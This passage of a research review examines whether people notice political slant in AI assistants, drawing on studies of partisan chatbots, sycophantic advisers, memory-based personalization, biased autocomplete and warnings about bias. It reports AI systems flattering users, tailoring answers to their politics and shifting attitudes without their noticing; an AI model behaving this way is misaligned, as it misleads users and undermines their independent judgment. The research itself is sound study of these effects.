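The gap between 10% and 30% fits the news studies, where people were quicker to see slant against their own side. But writers who disagreed with the assistant also had another clue. The researchers had designed it to keep arguing its side even when the writer argued the opposite, so it kept finishing these writers' sentences with claims they didn't believe, while writers who agreed with it would just have found it helpful.

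The way the researchers sorted people may also have widened the gap. To avoid committing participants to a position, they waited until the end of the study to ask about people's earlier views, and by then the assistant had affected the answers. Some people who had changed their minds without noticing may therefore have remembered agreeing all along and been counted in the group that agreed with the assistant. That would lower the rate of noticing in that group and raise it in the group that disagreed. The effect on the answers was small, so it probably accounts for only a little of the difference.

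The low percentages are harder to interpret. The question asked about reasonableness and balance together, and a person can find a suggestion reasonable without thinking it balanced. The control group had no assistant, so nobody rated an even-handed one, and there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 10% and 30%. The subject, social media, was also not very partisan. The researchers chose it partly to avoid entrenched views, and people may be more alert to slant when the topic is abortion or gun control.

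### Polite disagreement

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot openly disagrees with them, as a check in an experiment on polarization. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. They then discussed it with GPT-4.1, which presented itself as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers randomized the chatbot's party and position separately, so a Democrat might get a Democratic chatbot that disagreed or a Republican one that agreed.

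Right after the conversation, participants said whether the chatbot had "mostly" agreed or disagreed with their views, and 73.4% were correct. Accuracy differed greatly between the two kinds of conversation.

| Party the chatbot claimed | Correct when it agreed | Correct when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 96.5% | 53.6% |
| The other party | 81.5% | 62.8% |

Overall, 58% of the people whose chatbot disagreed with them recognized it. Assuming everyone who got the question wrong gave the opposite answer, 11% of those whose chatbot agreed with them thought it disagreed. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4. They are surprisingly close to the 54% and 15% in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, given that this task looks much easier. Participants here knew the chatbot's party, had chosen the subject and had just written down their own view. They also don't seem to have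 skimmed the replies, since they typically spent about 30 seconds on each before typing.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone made its disagreement less obvious. They had instructed it to stay civil, and a civil opponent usually begins by acknowledging what is right in the other person's view. Some participants may also have been right. The team had checked beforehand that the chatbot kept to its assigned position, but a model that makes enough polite concessions can end up agreeing more than it disagrees.

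The party label influenced people's judgments too. About half of the chatbots claiming each party disagreed with the participant. But only 29% of participants said that a chatbot from their own party had disagreed with them, compared with 41% for a chatbot from the other party. Participants' expectations partly shaped what they perceived, as happened with Turner's students when they believed a story came from CNN or Fox.

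This experiment tested only whether people can recognize a stated position, but it shows that people can easily think a chatbot agrees with them when it doesn't. AI companies may make this mistake easier by training their models to be courteous.

### Left-wing and right-wing fact-checkers

For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on a more recent model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was told to convey left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans each checked four political headlines with one chatbot and four with the other.

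The researchers didn't tell participants that the chatbots were partisan, but they wanted the slant to be recognizable, whereas Fisher and colleagues had tried to hide it. Each chatbot's introduction listed some of its sources, such as *Mother Jones* and *The Guardian* for one and Breitbart and Fox News for the other. Citations in the answers carried blue or red badges showing each source's leaning.

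At the end, participants placed themselves and each chatbot on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. He and colleagues report that most people perceived the difference between the chatbots correctly. They compared how far people placed themselves from chatbots built to share their politics with how far they placed themselves from chatbots built to oppose them. The difference, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.29. This means that if you pick one distance at random from each set, the opposing chatbot will be further away about 64% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% if people saw no difference.

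Distance is an indirect measure of detection, so this result may not be as poor as it looks given all the clues. Suppose a slightly liberal person places the left-wing chatbot two points to their left and the right-wing chatbot two points to their right. They have put both on the correct side, but they add nothing to the difference because they are equally far from each. The 0.29 therefore can't be converted into a share of people who recognized the slant, and it probably understates how many did.

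The chatbots also had limited room to be partisan. Both had to start with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite a fact-checking organization if possible, and both judged most headlines correctly. The remaining slant was in their sources and explanations.

In the second experiment, 293 other people saw the same lists of outlets and then chose one chatbot for all eight headlines. Of the liberals, 88.8% picked the left-wing chatbot, and 64.2% of the conservatives picked the right-wing one. They chose before reading any answers, so many of them could identify the chatbot they wanted from the outlets' names alone.

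Recognizing an opposing chatbot did little to stop people from believing it. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline in the first experiment, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. It rose slightly more if the chatbot shared the person's politics, but the difference was negligible (a Cliff's delta of 0.11). Because the researchers assigned the chatbots, this comparison avoids the problem of asking about bias afterwards. However, believing an accurate fact-check is sensible even when the source is on the other side, and someone who does so might still reject that source's advice on how to spend a city's money.

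### How much depends on how blatant the slant is?

None of these experiments varied the strength of the slant while keeping everything else the same, so we can only judge its effect by comparing different studies. Across those studies, people did not consistently notice blatant slant more often than subtle slant. Nearly every full sentence the writing assistant suggested was one-sided, yet its users were the least likely to notice. Four in ten people missed the slant even when GPT-4.1 openly disagreed with them about a subject they cared about.

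Part of the explanation may be that "blatant" can mean either extreme or obvious to the reader. Fisher and colleagues had the chatbot take extreme positions in discreet language, on subjects that most people knew little about. Depending on party and topic, between 53% and 75% of participants reported no prior knowledge, so they could hardly have noticed what the chatbot left out. Someone who had followed the debate over zoning for years would probably have found the same answers more slanted.

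The user's purpose may also affect whether they notice slant. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, and a recommendation to spend more on schools may not look like bias to someone who has just asked for an opinion. In the opinion task, only about 6% asked for its opinion, and four in five began by asking what the subject was, using the chatbot much like a search engine. The researchers asked about bias only once, after both tasks, so their figures can't show which kind of use made the slant easier to see.

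People may not notice that a chatbot is slanted even when they can compare it with an ordinary one. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot shifted their judgments substantially, and the control did not. Yet participants were unaware that the first was trying to persuade them, and they found both equally likable and convincing. The sample was small and the subject was moral rather than partisan, but the result suggests that a chatbot can change people's judgments substantially without their noticing that it is trying to.

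Even so, a weaker slant should be harder to notice, other things being equal. The figures from Fisher and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how quickly detection would fall. Suppose people still need an equally strong impression of slant to say "biased", and that halving the slant halves the gap between the average impressions left by the partisan and neutral chatbots.

| Strength of slant | d′ | Share who would call it biased |
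|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 1.12 | 54% |
| Half as strong | 0.56 | 32% |
| A quarter as strong | 0.28 | 23% |
| None | 0 | 15% |

The top and bottom rows are measurements, and the others are estimates. They would be wrong if, for example, people ignore slant until it reaches a certain strength. If the estimates are roughly right, a chatbot with a quarter of the slant would draw only 8 more complaints per 100 users than a neutral one.

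Commercial assistants probably belong in the lower part of the table, since their makers don't instruct them to answer as political radicals. Their slant may also show only across many answers, as Phan and colleagues describe, although they tested models rather than users. A slant might be harder to notice in newer models than in GPT-3.5 because they write more skilfully, or easier because their answers are longer and often cite sources. The GPT-5.1 experiments can't settle which, because the outlet lists and colored badges revealed so much.

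## Does daily use make slant easier or harder to notice?

Most participants in the chatbot experiments used an unfamiliar program for a few short tasks before the researchers asked them about it. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for a year may have seen thousands of its answers. If a commercial assistant's slant is faint and shows only across many answers, that person should have a much better chance of noticing it. Noticing it also depends on how well they combine those answers and whether the answers are a fair sample.

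### What repetition can and can't fix

A reader who averages several impressions gets rid of some of the chance variation, while a steady slant remains. If the variation in one conversation is unrelated to the variation in the next, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of conversations (n):

d′ after n conversations = d′ after one conversation × √n

In estimates based on the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, a chatbot with a quarter of the original slant had a d′ of 0.28 after one session, and 23% of users would call it biased. After 16 sessions, d′ would be 1.12 and 54% of users would call it biased, with no increase in false alarms. After 64 sessions, about 89% would.

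Real users won't do this well. Many of their conversations have nothing to do with politics, and hardly anyone keeps a running average of how far each answer tilted. More importantly, averaging removes only random errors. It doesn't correct for an off-center idea of balance, like that of the hypothetical news reader above who placed the balance point half a standard deviation towards their own side.

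Suppose that reader now uses an AI assistant. An average of 16 impressions varies only a quarter as much as a single impression, so the reader can react to a tilt a quarter as large without more false alarms. The table shows how often they would reach each verdict.

| Assistant's true lean | Verdict | After 1 answer | After 4 answers | After 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation towards the user | "Leans my way" (right) | 31% | 50% | 84% |
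| Half a standard deviation towards the user | "Leans my way" (right) | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| A quarter of a standard deviation towards the user | "Leans against me" (wrong) | 23% | 31% | 50% |
| None | "Leans against me" (wrong) | 31% | 50% | 84% |

Daily use makes a strong slant toward the user's own views easier to notice. But if the slant matches the user's error in judging what is neutral, they won't notice it however many answers they read. If the assistant is perfectly balanced, they become more likely to call it hostile the more they use it.

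Practice might also make people better at noticing slant, but improving is much easier when they find out whether they were right. The highlighting that helped Hinterreiter's readers gave them that feedback by showing which words the experts had marked. An assistant's ordinary answers have no such marks, and a user who misses an omission may never learn about it.

### Agreement looks like neutrality

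A user's skewed sense of what is balanced matters more with an assistant than with a newspaper, because assistants tend to affirm what the user already thinks. Researchers call this sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant might give a conservative mostly conservative arguments and a liberal mostly liberal ones.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, tested how users perceive such an assistant. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, one with a chatbot instructed to question them, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

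*Sycophantic Chatbots Inflate People's Perceptions That They Are "Better Than Average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the other two experiments, which extended the design. In one, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. In the other, 1,183 people used GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the researchers separated chatbots that supplied facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

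Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The disagreeable chatbots did have instructions to oppose whatever the user believed, but the validating ones were just as deliberately slanted toward the user's views. Similarly, 30% of users of the writing assistant described earlier objected to its suggestions when it opposed their opinion, but only 10% did when it agreed.

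The chatbots that seemed unbiased still had an effect. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but each came from one brief conversation.

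The third experiment helps explain why users miss this kind of slant. Validation made the conversation enjoyable, but it was the one-sided facts that made attitudes more extreme. A user on guard against flattery would therefore be watching for the wrong thing. Selective facts are hard to spot in any answer, and probably harder when the reader is glad to hear them.

An ordinary assistant may do less to make attitudes more extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect of this kind, although the researchers had expected one.

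### Two advisers that both seemed objective

The same confusion may arise outside politics. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave each person a version that treated their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or one that treated them as the opposite.

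The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did when given the same conversations. People who used it were more convinced afterward that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

Participants also wrote a few sentences about their impressions of the AI. In an appendix to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that 7% of reflections on the sycophantic version and 8% of those on the other described the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

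Stanford University (2026) announced that participants had called both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, which suggested that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. That reading goes too far if it rests on the 7% and 8%, which count only people who brought up objectivity without prompting. More than nine in ten did not, and someone can notice that an adviser is flattering them but write about something else. The researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory. The safer conclusion is that people praised an adviser's objectivity about as often whether it took their side or the other side.

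The study had no neutral adviser to compare with either version because, when the researchers tried out neutral answers, people often took them as approval. If users also do this with political answers, they mistake neutral answers for agreement as well as mistaking answers that agree with them for neutral ones.

Advice may also influence people more when they believe the adviser is objective. In another of the experiments, 801 people read a reply to an imagined conflict and rated how objective its writer seemed. Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on those who gave higher ratings. The researchers did not randomize these ratings, so people who were easier to persuade may have given higher ones.

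Familiarity with AI didn't seem to help, since sycophancy had similar effects on people with different amounts of experience. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that users know that models flatter them. Knowing this in general evidently doesn't help them identify which answers are flattery.

### Why an accurate assistant can feel worse

People might still notice sycophancy if it made an assistant seem less pleasant or trustworthy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found little sign of this. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. One had no added instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic.

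The researchers first tested the models without human users. On three sets of questions in which a user states an opinion, the ordinary version chose the matching answer 72% to 80% of the time. A model that ignored the user's opinion would average 50%. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

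Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek, and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary version. For respect, it averaged 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

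Naveed and Fain didn't ask whether the assistant was biased, so their results can't show that people mistake accuracy for slant. The accuracy-first version also differed in tone, which participants may have disliked more than its disagreement.

Participants gave the ordinary version and the two sycophantic versions similar ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust, even though the versions behaved very differently in the tests. With about 50 people for each version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, a user who judges an assistant by how trustworthy it feels might not notice if it became more sycophantic, and might wrongly trust it less if it became more accurate.

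Ordinary assistants do more than repeat their users' opinions, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision, some moral and some practical. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, the opposite of what the vast majority of surveyed experts had predicted. The model still flattered people and gave more points for their initial leanings than against them, but the information in its advice generally outweighed this sycophancy.

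People who used AI more often outside the experiment moved further from their initial leanings, and participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice. This is evidence against the idea that heavy users have settled into an echo chamber. It doesn't show that they notice slant, because the experiment measured what people chose. Someone can learn something useful from an answer without realizing that most of its points came from one side.

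### Answers that change with the user

Averaging works only if the assistant's slant stays constant, and personalization undermines this. ChatGPT, for example, uses earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything.

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the most realistic test so far, an audit by Princeton researchers just before the American midterm elections. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants reported their party, ideology, feelings about each party and voting plans. The researchers never shared this information with ChatGPT, although it may have inferred some of it from past conversations.

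Each participant installed a browser extension that sent questions to ChatGPT through their own account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. One was about how the tariffs had affected the country. Another was about whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race and included a statement that the user cared most about the cost of living.

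The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The duplicates matter because ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary even when the settings stay the same. The researchers could measure that variation by comparing the two answers given with memory off, then see whether turning memory on added to it.

Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer's slant on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The judges were not told whether memory was on.

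Memory changed the assistant's answers. The gap between a personalized and an unpersonalized answer was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two unpersonalized answers (p < 0.001). With memory on, answers also moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party (p < 0.05).

This shift of 0.10 standard deviations is very small. The researchers equate 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, so 0.10 is about 0.08 points. The average would change by the same amount if one answer in twelve moved by a single point and the rest stayed the same. If you picked one answer with memory on and one with memory off at random, the one with memory on would lean further toward the user about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory made no difference. A single user would need at least hundreds of answers to see the shift.

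The slant also seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, which users are unlikely to check. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Users who watched for endorsements, loaded language or partisan links would have found almost nothing.

The researchers say these results are preliminary and the numbers may change. The ratings depend on how two language models classify slant, and people willing to install the extension may not be typical users. The audit may also understate personalization, because a model can often still access a user's name, approximate location and usage data when memory is off. The audit compared memory settings rather than new and old accounts, so it doesn't show whether the shift grows as an assistant gathers more information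 about someone.

Shifting answers toward a user's politics can make them more or less neutral. If ChatGPT's unpersonalized answers lean slightly left, personalization would make them a little more slanted for Democrats and a little less slanted for Republicans. Both groups would get answers closer to their own politics, and that is the shift people are least likely to object to.

### Tests with invented users

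Researchers have found more obvious changes when they give a model clearer clues about a user's politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened new ChatGPT accounts, using GPT-4o, for three invented users. One expressed typical Republican opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programs, one expressed typical Democratic opinions, and one expressed no views. They never told ChatGPT which party the users supported.

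ChatGPT received the opinions either through conversations that its memory could store or through custom instructions, a setting where users can describe themselves. It then answered eight questions about other subjects. Its answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic user.

The researchers also measured how many words the answers had in common. The answers given to the user with no stated views overlapped most with those given to the Democratic user with custom instructions. If this pattern holds generally, Democrats would find personalization especially hard to notice, because their tailored answers look most like the default.

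Users may also find it hard to guess what an assistant remembers. ChatGPT saved nothing when the Democratic user's opinions were repeated up to ten times. It saved a memory only after eight messages discussing abortion, then saved the user's support for diversity programs from a single sentence. It saved nothing from the Republican user's eleven messages in favor of gun rights. The study used three accounts and eight questions, so chance could explain some of the differences between the answers, but it shows that a political remark can influence later answers on unrelated subjects.

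*LLMs Are Ideological Chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with a clearer result. The researchers asked 21 models how far they agreed with 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a description of a left-wing user, and with a description of a right-wing one. The researchers combined the answers into an index from −4 (furthest left) to +4 (furthest right).

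Without information about the user, 20 of the 21 models scored left of zero. When given a description of the user, all 21 moved toward that user's side, and most crossed to the right of zero for a right-wing user. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models. They were largest on the economy and security, and smaller on corruption and democratic institutions.

The Brazilian test shows how much models can shift their answers to suit a user's politics, but its design made large shifts likely. It explicitly stated the user's politics and required the models to give a rating instead of an explanation. The Princeton audit is a better guide to what happens in an ordinary account. Still, many people mention their politics when they ask a political question, and they may get answers closer to those in the Brazilian test. If a conservative and a progressive both do this, each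 could accurately report that the same assistant leans their way.

### Having nothing to compare with

Someone who uses a single assistant also has no easy way to learn what its answers leave out. The closest long-run evidence comes from television. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid randomly selected regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week. They report the results in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

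After a month, the regular Fox viewers who had switched to CNN knew more about subjects that CNN covered heavily and Fox did not. They had also become more doubtful that Fox would report it if Donald Trump did something bad. The viewers who kept to their usual habits also watched Fox regularly, but their familiarity with the channel had not taught them the same things.

Some of this change may have been persuasion. CNN has its own slant and often criticizes Fox, so the viewers who switched may have adopted its opinion of Fox instead of noticing Fox's slant themselves. Most of them went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and most of the effects had faded two months later, so if comparison does reveal slant, people may need to keep comparing.

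A user can put the same question to two assistants in a minute, but may judge them on something other than slant. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose the others to say they picked their chatbot because it understood them best.

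People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So some participants seem to have been looking for objectivity when they compared the chatbots, and others for understanding. People can also fail to notice which of two chatbots is trying to persuade them, as in the earlier experiment on moral judgments.

Two assistants may also share a slant. Most of the 43 models that Peng and colleagues tested leaned left or center-left, so a user who gets similar answers from two of them can't conclude that either is neutral. The Fox viewers, by contrast, learned something from CNN because it covered different stories.

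### What happens over several weeks

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who use a politically slanted assistant for weeks come to notice the slant. The closest is another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which lasted three weeks and was about personal advice. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations with it about topics such as relationships, careers and habits.

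At the end, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and the ratings matched the researchers' intentions. People can therefore describe an assistant's manner fairly well after weeks of use, at least when someone asks them directly. They may still fail to recognize slant, because a user can know that an assistant is supportive and still believe that its account of a subject is complete.

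Most of participants' ratings after each conversation stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks. Only their rating of how well the AI understood them rose, and it rose faster for the sycophantic chatbot than for the neutral one. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the rise didn't come from their learning about users. If people take feeling understood as a sign of fairness, longer use could make a friendly slant harder to notice. This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask about political slant.

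A direct test would randomly assign liberals and conservatives to use a left-leaning, right-leaning or ordinary assistant for several weeks. Researchers would need to ask different people about bias each week, since the question would put participants on alert. They would also need the group with the ordinary assistant to measure false alarms. On the present evidence, people would most likely get better at noticing slant in an assistant that opposes their views, but improve much less if the assistant agrees with them.

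## Do people notice when an assistant changes their views, and does a warning help?

Users who miss an assistant's slant might still discover it by noticing that their own opinions have moved, but they would need to remember what they used to think, which can be hard. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970), people wrote essays against their own views, and their opinions moved toward what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. People in the control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately, though this is easy for anyone whose opinion hasn't changed.

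Nisbett and Wilson (1977) cite this experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of how well people can explain their own judgments. They argue that people who give a reason for a judgment are often guessing at plausible causes rather than remembering how they made it. If so, people will identify a real influence when it is conspicuous and plausible, and miss it otherwise. A ten-minute argument with a chatbot about rent control would then be easier to identify as an influence than a suggested phrase glanced at while typing an email.

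*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this view, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. Some of Bem and McConnell's essay writers, for example, may have known that they had changed their minds but preferred to look consistent.

People also tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves. W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983, as *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* recounts. *Understanding the third-person perception*, a meta-analysis of 106 studies, found that the effect is robust and depends partly on whether the influence seems desirable. Someone might deny that a campaign advertisement swayed them but readily admit that a documentary changed their views.

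When most people believe they are less easily swayed than most others, many of them must be wrong. But they may be overestimating how gullible others are rather than underestimating the influence on themselves. The third-person effect is therefore a reason to doubt users who say an assistant hasn't affected them, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

### Search rankings and AI summaries

In 2015, well before AI assistants became common, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India, according to Mind Matters (2025), a technology commentary site. Search results that favored one candidate shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups, often without participants noticing.

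In one of their experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% of participants noticed the bias. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, notes that those who did moved even further toward the favored candidate than the others, and suggests that they may have trusted computers too much. Alternatively, people who read the results more closely may have been both more likely to notice the bias and more exposed to it.

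The research has drawn criticism. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company had found the methodology flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), though Google had an obvious interest in saying so. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, contrasts the "20% or more" in the paper's summary with the 80% Epstein cited to the press. The larger figure applies only to particular groups.

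The choice of participants also limits how far the results apply to ordinary users. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) extended the work to answer boxes and voice assistants in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. They asked 1,736 Americans about candidates for prime minister of Australia to make sure that the participants were undecided. People who know almost nothing about a contest are probably easier to sway than people who have followed it for months, and they have no earlier opinion to compare with their new one.

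AI summaries now often appear above search results. In the experiment described in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2,004 Americans each saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most also saw a 100-word summary of the results, written by GPT-4o with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

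The summaries moved people's attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale compared with seeing no summary. All their information was also in the results below, so their influence presumably came from which information they included and how prominently it appeared. Counterarguments on the same page didn't cancel the effect. Summaries of harms also changed support for regulation by about a third of a point, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on it.

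People trusted summaries that emphasized benefits as much as those that emphasized harms, and were no more inclined to switch off one kind than the other. This doesn't show that they overlooked the slant. A person can trust a list of benefits to be accurate while knowing that it leaves out the harms, and the researchers did not ask whether the summaries were balanced. Participants also couldn't click on the results, as a curious or suspicious user might.

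### When the assistant finishes the sentence

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested influence, awareness and warnings together in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. It builds on the earlier study of an opinionated writing assistant, in which Jakesch and colleagues found that few users thought the assistant had affected them. In that study, 34% of people who agreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their thinking, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed.

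In one of the two new experiments described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. A control group wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor standardized testing. Another group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

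Afterward, everyone answered questions about testing, along with questions on several unrelated topics to help hide the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the assistant's influence didn't come only from the information it supplied.

About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their attitudes also shifted toward its position. The researchers did not randomize who accepted suggestions, so these people may have differed from the others. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none were probably more opposed to testing to begin with, which makes their shift more striking.

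*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people writing with AI evaluate and elaborate on the ideas in front of them instead of searching their memory for ideas. Even a writer who rejects a suggestion about the benefits of testing has thought about those benefits. The essay feels like the writer's own work, and most of it is, so the assistant doesn't seem like a plausible cause of the opinion in the essay.

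Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify why people's opinions changed. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant ran on GPT-4 this time, and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People again moved toward its position, while the control group did not move. This strengthens the result because the researchers could compare each person's new opinion with a recorded one instead of relying on memory.

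In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Opponents of the death penalty do argue this, so the suggestion would not look out of place in an essay. The assistant was slanted because it always suggested arguments for the same side.

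Roughly three quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". As in the earlier study, the question didn't separate reasonableness from balance. Most participants also completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

Many of the people who denied being influenced could have been right. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a quarter of people moved two points and the rest didn't move. In the second case, three quarters of people could truthfully deny any influence. To find out how many were mistaken, researchers would need to compare each person's denial with their change in opinion, allowing for the small variation in people's answers that occurs anyway.

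The second experiment also tested warnings by telling some people before they wrote, and others immediately afterward, that the AI was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work, partly because similar ones had reduced the influence of misinformation in other studies.

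### A warning that did reduce persuasion

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a warning about bias can make ChatGPT less persuasive. Their experiment, mentioned earlier, randomized who was given reason to believe ChatGPT was biased. Fisher and colleagues did not randomize this, and they found no sign that noticing bias reduced its effect.

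In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief with GPT-4.1. Each held at least one of six beliefs that the researchers classed as misconceptions because most academic economists reject them. These included the claims that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to persuade people to adopt the economists' view, without making up evidence or deceiving them. It had three turns to do so.

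Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- The control group saw no information about bias.
- One group read a general statement that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts.
- Another read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party's side, so its answers might too.
- The last group read a similar warning with details and a photograph suggesting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favored the opposing party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

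In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 points after the stronger one about Altman. The Altman warning reduced the drop by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the shorter warning reduced it by 23%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general statement did.

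People who had strongly held a misconception were also less likely to abandon it completely if they received the stronger warning (22.1%, compared with 34.4% in the control group).

The warning may have removed more than 28% of the persuasion. The researchers selected people because they agreed with a misconception, and some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again, even without a conversation. This drift would be about the same in every group, so it doesn't explain the 0.34-point difference between the groups. But it would mean that the chatbot caused less than the full 1.20-point change, and that the warning removed a larger share of the chatbot's influence. For example, if 0.20 points of the change would have happened anyway, the warning removed 34% of the persuasion. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so the size of this drift is unknown.

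The transcripts suggest how people resisted. An AI judge compared participants' messages in pairs for signs of arguing with the chatbot or dismissing it. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. They also rated the chatbot as less persuasive, which matched the measured difference between the groups.

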